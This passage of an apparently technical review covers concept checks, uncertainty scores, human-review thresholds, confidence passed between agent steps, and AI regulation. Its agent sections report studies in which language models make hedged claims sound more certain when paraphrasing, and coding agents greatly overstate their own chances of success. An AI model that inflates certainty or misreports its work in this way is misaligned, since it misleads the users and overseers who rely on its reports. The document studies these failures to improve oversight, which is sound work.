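This is good evidence that using concepts along with uncertainty helps when choosing training images. Uncertain images tend to resemble one another, and choosing images with varied concepts reduces the repetition. Variety may have helped CAFD in a similar way, since CAFD's metric also rewards it. Neither result shows that concepts identify wrong answers that a confidence score would miss.

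### Concept heatmaps

Hu, Gopinath, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, come closer to using concepts to warn of errors. They use the same ResNet18 classifier, ten-class RIVAL10 dataset and map to CLIP as Mangal and colleagues. For each image, a program compares all 18 concepts with one another, producing a grid of 324 true-or-false statements such as "wheels > ears".

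The researchers make two summary grids for each label, one from images that the classifier got right and one from images that it got wrong. A statement counts as true in a summary if it holds for at least 60% of the images. The program compares a new image's grid with both summaries:

overlap = statements true in both grids / statements true in either grid

It flags the image if its grid overlaps more with the summary of wrong answers.

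The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, but the results for ordinary mistakes don't support this. The rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, while the overall rate is 16.3%. An overall rate for the same decisions can't be lower than the lowest class rate, so the 16.3% probably comes from a different calculation, perhaps one that used a single pair of summaries for all classes. The test also contained only about 41 errors, or roughly four per class.

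Hu and colleagues don't compare the heatmaps with the classifier's ordinary confidence, but their results do allow a comparison with a simple check that flags an image if CLIP's label differs from the classifier's. ResNet18 got 163 test images wrong, and CLIP labelled 145 of those correctly. CLIP's overall accuracy implies that it was wrong on about 42 images that ResNet18 got right.

| Check | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
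|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, average of the ten class rates | 74% | 28% | 0.73 |
| Heatmaps, reported total | 16% | 5% | 0.56 |
| CLIP gives a different label | at least 89% | about 1% | at least 0.94 |

Comparing labels works far better than the heatmaps here. Hu and colleagues argue that CLIP takes too much computation to run on every image, whereas the heatmaps need only the affine map. That difference may matter on a small device, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps catch errors other checks miss.

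The heatmaps are more useful for finding the cause of an error. If CLIP gets the right label from its own embedding of an image but the wrong one from ResNet18's translated embedding, the fault is probably in the part of ResNet18 that builds the embedding. If it gets the right label from both, the fault is probably in the last layer, which turns the embedding into a label. Of the 145 errors, 61 fit the first pattern and 84 the second. The researchers tested this method by damaging one part of the network at a time. When they damaged the embedding part, the method attributed 4,271 errors to that part and 405 to the last layer.

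Concept checks have little to detect in last-layer errors. For trucks misclassified this way, only two of the 72 relevant concept comparisons differed by more than 0.2 from those for correctly classified trucks. The network represented wheels and metal much as usual but still gave the wrong label.

The method did better on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. For one common attack, it caught 74% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. It caught only 10% of images from an attack that rarely fooled ResNet18, because the concepts in those images had barely changed.

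### Confidence from ranked concepts

Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, do compare their method with ordinary confidence. They use CLIP itself as the classifier and give each category a list of K visual concepts. For a camel, these include humps and a shaggy coat. A program ranks the concepts of all the categories by their similarity to the image and keeps the top K. In the simple version,

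confidence = top-K concepts that belong to the predicted category / K

A second version gives more weight to concepts near the top. If K is 10 and the first seven concepts belong to "camel", the simple version gives a confidence of 0.70 and the weighted one 0.82.

The AUROC of the weighted version, compared with the highest class probability from ordinary CLIP, was:

| Dataset | Class probability, ViT-B/32 | Ranked concepts, ViT-B/32 | Class probability, ResNet-101 | Ranked concepts, ResNet-101 |
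|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.860 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.805 |
| ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.809 | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.617 | 0.690 |
| RESISC45 (satellite) | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.681 | 0.743 |

ViT-B/32 and ResNet-101 are two versions of CLIP's image network. The gains are mostly small, except for ResNet-101 on satellite pictures, where CLIP's accuracy is poor. Some of the gain may come from a change in which labels are wrong, because the method uses concepts to choose the label as well as to rate it. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, for example, accuracy rose from 58% to 63%. An existing method that averages each category's concept similarities had the same accuracy and an AUROC of 0.808, so the ranking added almost nothing there.

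Nguyen and colleagues focus more on overconfident errors. They set the threshold so that 95% of correct answers pass, then count the errors that also pass. With ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, 69.2% of errors passed using the simple version of the concept score, compared with 72.9% using ordinary confidence.

One of their examples shows why a concept check sometimes helps. CLIP confidently labelled a ship as a car because there was a road in the picture. The top concepts included "four wheels" for a car and "cargo area" for a truck, and the confidence score fell because these wrong concepts pointed to two different vehicles. If they had all belonged to "car", the score would have stayed high.

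### Sorting uncertainty by human categories

Boggust and colleagues' method, abstraction alignment, starts from the model's uncertainty and asks how much of it human categories explain. People supply a hierarchy, such as one that puts oak and maple under "tree". A program adds up the probabilities within each broader category and calculates

abstraction match = entropy over the specific classes − entropy over the broader categories

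Suppose an image classifier splits its probability 60/20/20 between three classes for each of two images. The entropy over classes is 0.95 nats for both. In the first image, all three classes are trees, so the entropy over broader categories is 0 and human categories explain all of the uncertainty. In the second, the classes belong to three unrelated categories, so the entropy over categories is still 0.95 nats and the categories explain none of it. Both images get the same confidence score, but a user who only needs to know that the picture shows a tree can accept the first prediction.

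Boggust and colleagues applied this to a classifier that was 67.7% accurate on CIFAR-100, a dataset whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader categories. In nearly half of its decisions, the classifier was confident in one class or kept its uncertainty within one category. These decisions included only 18% of its mistakes, which implies an error rate of about 12% for them and about 50% for the rest. The difference is large, but the first group includes all the answers in which the classifier was confident in one class, and Boggust and colleagues don't report how well entropy alone would have separated the mistakes.

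The method can't detect when a model confidently misuses a concept. If a classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 1, the entropy is 0 at both levels. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that relying on uncertainty limits what they can measure when a model is confident, and suggest reading categories from the model's internal state instead.

### Tests on language models

Few comparable tests exist for language models. Boggust and colleagues applied their method to five older ones, using a dictionary-like network of words as the hierarchy. In one case, a model's most likely answer for a musician's profession was wrong, but nearly all of its probability was on types of artist. One of the three experts they interviewed suggested that when a model is unsure of the exact answer in this way, it could give a less specific one, such as "artist". The study didn't measure how many errors this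 would prevent.

*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) comes closer to addressing this question. It predicts a language model's errors from the probabilities the model assigns to words in its input, and compares these predictions with ones based on output confidence. Focusing on phrases that the model might misread often improved the predictions, especially for larger models, but made little difference or made them worse for some smaller ones. The method requires someone to mark or infer those phrases. It also doesn't directly test whether the model has misapplied a concept, since a model could assign a high probability to a phrase such as "take a shot" and still misread it.

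Some evidence also weighs against relying on single named features inside a model. *The Confidence Manifold* examined 24,576 features from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. Only 307 correlated significantly with whether an answer was correct, and each explained less than 6% of the variation. A linear probe on the whole activation vector explained at least 35%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the features came from a middle layer while the best probe used a later one, and several features together might do better. But it suggests that a developer who only wants to detect errors should start with a probe, even though its weights are harder to interpret.

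The potemkin tasks would work well for a direct test because experts have already labelled how models apply each concept. A researcher could record the usual uncertainty scores for every answer, add the model's results on related questions about the same concept, and measure whether the combination predicts errors on new questions better than the scores alone.

### When matching people does not improve performance

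A concept check can also flag differences that cause no errors. *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision models on how closely they matched people's similarity judgements and how well they learned from a few examples. Models that matched people closely and models that matched them very poorly both learned better than those in between. The closest matches also coped better with changed or misleading images. Matching people therefore seems to be one way, but not the only way, to get a reliable vision model.

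Studdiford and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where GPT-5.4's greater ability did not bring a closer match to people. However, Boggust and colleagues cite work in which training a model with human categories helped it generalise.

Sometimes the human categories don't suit the task. The CIFAR-100 hierarchy puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. If a classifier gives "shark" a probability of 0.6 and "whale" and "dolphin" 0.2 each, moving to the broader categories lowers the entropy only from 0.95 to 0.67, so most of the uncertainty looks misaligned. But the confusion is understandable, because the pictures are 32 pixels wide and all three animals are large, grey and in the sea. Boggust and colleagues suggest replacing the hierarchy with one based on appearance if the user only needs visual categories. A zoologist would still need to tell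 the animals apart, which would require better pictures.

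## Using both checks in a deployed system

For each output, a deployed system can answer on its own, pass the case to a person or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how bad each outcome would be. An uncertainty score helps estimate that likelihood, and concept tests identify kinds of cases in which the system should not rely on the estimate.

### Costs and thresholds

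Suppose an undetected error costs 50 and a human review costs 5, in any unit of money or harm. If an answer has a probability p of being right, answering alone costs 50 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than 5 only if p is above 90%. In general, the system should answer alone if

p > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an undetected error)

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) uses this rule to decide whether a language model should route a support ticket itself. The penalty is 0 for choosing the right team, 1 for passing the ticket to a person and 5 for choosing the wrong team, so the break-even point is an 80% chance that the model's choice is right.

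The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected cost of reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers get 4% of cases wrong, the expected cost of a review is 5 + 0.04 × 50 = 7, and the threshold falls to 86%.

Abstaining makes sense when a person would not do much better than the model. Suppose telling the user that the system can't answer costs 12. Reviewing an ordinary case costs 7, so review is better than abstaining. But if a photograph is so blurred that reviewers would misjudge it 40% of the time, review costs 25, and abstaining is better unless the model is at least 76% likely to be right. If the question leaves something out, asking the user to clarify may cost less than either review or abstaining. Liang and colleagues list asking for clarification among the uses of an uncertainty score, along with revising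 an answer that the context doesn't support and checking the model's reasoning.

When reviewers are scarce, they should review the cases with the largest expected saving, which aren't always the most uncertain ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that this is the best way to choose k cases for review. Suppose a missed weapon costs 50, a false alarm costs 10, a review costs 5, and reviewers are always right. Reviewing a "no weapon" label with a 15% chance of being wrong saves an expected 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. Reviewing a "weapon" label with a 30% chance of being wrong loses an expected 2, because the expected false-alarm cost is only 3.

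A developer can also ask whether deferral is worth having at all. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the review cost below which it pays. In simple terms,

break-even review cost = reduction in average error cost per case / share of cases deferred

If deferring 20% of cases cuts the average error cost per case from 4 to 1.5, reviews are worthwhile at any price up to 12.5 each. Deferring the same share using a random score would cut the error cost only to 3.2, so reviews would break even at 4 each and lose money at 5.

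### How poor calibration moves the threshold

The 90% threshold applies to the real chance of being right, which may differ from the confidence a model states. Take an overconfident model, with the original costs of 50 and 5 and perfect reviewers:

| Stated confidence | Share right | Cost of answering alone | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 3 | Answer |
| 95% | 85% | 7.5 | Review |
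| 91% | 76% | 12 | Review |
| 60% | 40% | 30 | Review |

A system that used the stated confidence as is would answer without human review in the second and third rows and lose money on both. The threshold should be about 97% stated confidence, where 90% of answers are right. With an underconfident model, the system would instead send people answers they don't need to check.

The 20-point gap in the last row doesn't change the decision, since a review is cheaper either way. Labels are therefore most useful near the threshold. With 100 labelled answers there, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and with 400 the margin is about three.

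In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) chose a confidence threshold below which a person reviews a language model's decision about whether a post breaks the rules. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and the cost of an error from lost customers, and found that a review cost 0.64 times as much as an error. With calibrated scores and perfect reviewers, the threshold should be 0.36, but the best one on their validation data was near 0.5. Their cost formula may partly explain the difference. It adds the cost of an undetected error and also subtracts the same amount when a review catches one, so it counts the error twice. That alone would raise the calculated threshold to 0.68. A developer who copies the method should count each error once and then try several thresholds on labelled cases.

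### When confidence gets lost between steps

Many systems now use language models as agents that plan, call tools and pass results to one another. If a component passes on only its decision, the next one has no information about whether that decision was a near-tie or a clear choice. A doubtful decision then becomes a tidy search query or database field that looks reliable, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues call confidence laundering (*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, 2026). In their tests, passing on an uncertainty signal made the next component less overconfident for every model they tried. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) adds that scoring only the later output may not help, because a model can be confident in a conclusion that relies on a faulty input.

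Stating uncertainty in the text is not a safe remedy, because models can change it when they rewrite. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. The models changed how certain the sentence sounded in 12.5% to 75% of outputs, depending on the model and the task. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. One Claude 4.5 model raised it in 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Changing the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it.

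A judge model made these comparisons. It matched the average human judgment better than a typical person did, but people agreed only weakly about which sentence sounded more certain, so the rates are rough.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through 100 successive calls to a Gemini model, each instructing it to share the important parts. On average, about nine of the 26 details they tracked survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly. In a separate test, texts that began with different levels of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence. A long chain may therefore make well-supported claims sound less certain and doubtful claims sound more certain.

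### Why multiplying confidences can fail

A ten-step task can pass a 90% threshold at every step and still need review. If each step has a 95% chance of success and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. With the costs above, leaving the task unchecked costs 20 on average.

But steps are rarely independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show the problem with a coin. Suppose two steps both succeed if it lands heads and both fail otherwise. Each has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%, but the real chance that both succeed is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the real chance is 0. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ,

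P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when they are independent and 85.5% of the time when their correlation is 0.5. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the exact chance that all of them succeed only if each probability is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did.

Lin and colleagues measured the difference in ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the measured success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs completed those steps without a mistake. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

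When confidences are multiplied across steps, overconfidence at each step can cause more error than dependence between steps. Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its stated confidences. Calibration error grew from 0.16 to 0.20 per question to between 0.36 and 0.53 per chain. Only one of the four conditions showed signs of correlated errors, and the correlation was weak (0.09) and barely distinguishable from zero. Even in that condition, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much as dependence to the gap between confidence and accuracy. Dependence may matter more in tasks where each step builds on the last.

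### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent can also state its chance of finishing the whole task, which avoids multiplication. Lin and colleagues asked for this forecast at every step and subtracted the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence:

| Agent | Task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | −10 points | +29 points |
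| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | +30 points | +83 points |

The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts, but all four rows show the same drift. An average over the whole run can hide it, because early underconfidence cancels late overconfidence. On ALFWorld, successful runs tended to finish early, so an agent still working at step 40 was usually failing, and its forecast didn't fall enough. The number of steps taken so far predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' forecasts. A developer should include step count as a baseline in any test, since it needs no extra computation.

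Checking only the final answer is often too late. Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through a run and Llama about a fifth of the way through, and both agents gave that action a confidence of about 85%. They often undid the damage, but at most 10% of these runs succeeded, because the repair used up the remaining steps.

Coding agents are overconfident too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 software tasks and had a second copy of each model review the finished work. On average, the reviewers estimated a 73% chance of success for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of tasks, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%.

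Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but more than doubled the price. Rescaling GPT's original estimates reduced their ECE to 0.01. But their AUROC was only 0.58, so even with perfect calibration they would be little help in choosing which patches to check. Lin and colleagues found the same limit on HotpotQA, where 25 labelled runs were usually enough to improve calibration but even 200 did not improve the ranking.

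Training may improve calibration more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for confidence that matches the outcome of the task, much as RLCR does for single answers. In ALFWorld, this cut the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but was less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

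### What to pass to the next component

Even a calibrated score leaves out information that a later component may need. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LProp* that revising an answer requires knowing the alternatives. Their method passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed form of the model's internal state. A trained network then adjusts the weights as evidence arrives.

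The LProp paper compares its method with others, including SAUP and UProp. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains that SAUP weights each step's uncertainty by its context, while UProp separates a step's own uncertainty from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. On yes-or-no questions from BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, LProp had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.59 for SAUP, 0.56 for UProp and 0.70 for the best of the four competing methods. But LProp needs training and access to the model's internal state, so it won't work with most commercial models.

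A plain record can carry much of the same information between any two components. For a security camera it might read:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The person at gate 2 is holding a gun |
| Confidence | 30%, calibrated on 500 images that guards labelled |
| Rival answers | Camera 50%, phone 20% |
| Key term | "Gun" includes realistic replicas |
| Evidence | One blurred frame |
| Unresolved | No clear view of the hands |
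| Versions | Image model, prompt and set of labels |

If a second frame rules out a camera, the next component can divide 30% by the remaining 50% to get a 60% chance of a gun, which it could not do from the claim and the 30% alone. The number also depends on how "gun" is defined. If a third of the "guns" at this site are replicas, the chance of a working firearm in the first frame is 20%. In Jha's example, a record like this would have kept the 30% and defined "shot" as a photograph. A program should copy the fields unchanged, because a language model might alter the certainty when summarising them.

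Existing designs contain most of these fields. The record in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) lists evidence and unresolved items, and the recipient must recheck the evidence before relying on it. *Handoff Debt* (2026) includes a line for remaining uncertainty in its sample note for coding agents. *StrokeGuard* (2026), a system for assessing stroke patients before they reach hospital, records whether a finding came from video or, if the video failed, from text. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that abstains gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, and the system refers the case to a suitable person.

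None of these includes a field for definitions, though adding one would be easy. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would prevent many errors.

### Choosing concepts to test

A definition in a record doesn't ensure that the model follows it. Testing every concept is impossible, so a developer has to choose:

1. List the terms on which a decision turns. A term belongs on the list if a different meaning would change what the system does.
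2. Write borderline cases for each term, preferably in pairs that differ in one feature, such as a soldier with a camera and the same soldier with a rifle.
3. Ask several of the people who will rely on the system to label the cases, without showing them the model's answers.
4. Compare the model with the labels, and report the cases on which people disagreed separately.
5. Repeat the comparison after any change to the model, the prompt or the judge.

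Words with a special meaning in a trade are good candidates. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* gives the example of someone asking what to do about a pig stuck in a pipe. In the oil and gas industry, a pig is a device for inspecting pipelines. A model that always treats "pig" as the animal would look certain under repeated sampling.

Cases from live use can add to the list. Bachar and colleagues let their moderation model choose between "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". The last option sends the case to the people who write the policy, since another reviewer with the same unclear rule might not do better. But a model that has settled on the wrong definition is unlikely to choose that option, so these flags can't replace the borderline cases.

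If the model fails on a term, the system should send every case that depends on that term to a person, regardless of the confidence score, until the developer has fixed the fault. Adding a definition to the prompt may be enough. The developer should then retest on new cases, because a prompt written to correct the old cases may work only on those.

Testing a short list of terms has a modest cost. Suppose a security company tests five terms with 40 cases each. Writing the 200 cases at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, and having three guards each spend a minute labelling every case takes another 10. If a routine review also takes five minutes and costs 5, the test costs as much as 320 reviews, or 1,600. Suppose also that the system handles 100,000 cases a year, misuses one concept in 1% of them, and gets half of those wrong without anyone noticing. At 50 per error, those 500 errors cost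 25,000. The test pays for itself within a year if it has more than about a 6% chance of finding such a fault and leading to a fix.

Forty cases can reveal serious misuse but can't show that a term is safe. A model that gets all 40 right could still be wrong on up to about 7% of similar cases. The error rate on borderline cases is also a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the developer chose those cases to be hard.

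Repeating the test costs much less because the labels still apply to a new model or prompt. The company can also use them to check a new judge model. It needs new labels only when its rules change or a different group of people starts using the system.

### How people react to displayed confidence

Displaying a model's confidence is useful only if it leads people to better decisions. In an experiment on over-reliance cited by Belem and colleagues, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

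Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence brought people's trust closer to the models' real accuracy.

Polished text can seem more credible. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, people rated text that had passed through 100 model calls as more credible than the original, although they remembered fewer facts from it. Few real systems chain that many calls, but the result suggests users may not notice when a system has removed the doubts from a report.

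Lin and colleagues note that the same estimate affects different operators differently, and call for researchers to judge displays by the decisions people make. A developer can do this with the costs already set. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a confidence display leads users to send 20 more wrong answers and 45 more right ones to review. The display avoids errors that would have cost 1,000 and adds 65 reviews that cost 325, so it is worth having. If users had sent only five more wrong answers to review, along with the same 45 right ones, the avoided errors and the extra reviews would each have come to 250.

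### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act, NIST's guidance and DNV's guide do not require an uncertainty score for each output or a test of whether a model's concepts match those of its users.

The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state in the instructions for use what the accuracy is and how it was measured. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and override it. An uncertainty score could help with all three requirements. The stated accuracy describes the system as a whole, so users can't work out from it which answers to doubt.

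Article 10 comes closest to addressing concepts, since it requires providers to set out their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. A company that trained a system on labels for "threat" would have to consider what those labels stand for, but the article doesn't require it to compare the finished model with the guards' judgements. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

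The US standards agency NIST asks organisations, in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), to document a system's knowledge limits and to report how uncertain their performance test results are. The framework also mentions construct validation, which means checking that a measure captures what it is meant to. A concept test would be one way to do that, but the framework doesn't prescribe it. NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that a system should operate only when it is sufficiently confident in its output, but leaves the threshold to the developer.

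In its guide, DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls for best practices in each industry and procedures to certify uncertainty methods. The guide is advisory. DNV also recommends "concept-level" analysis, but this means scoring the separate facts and claims in an answer, so a model could score well on every claim and still use "pig" to mean the animal.
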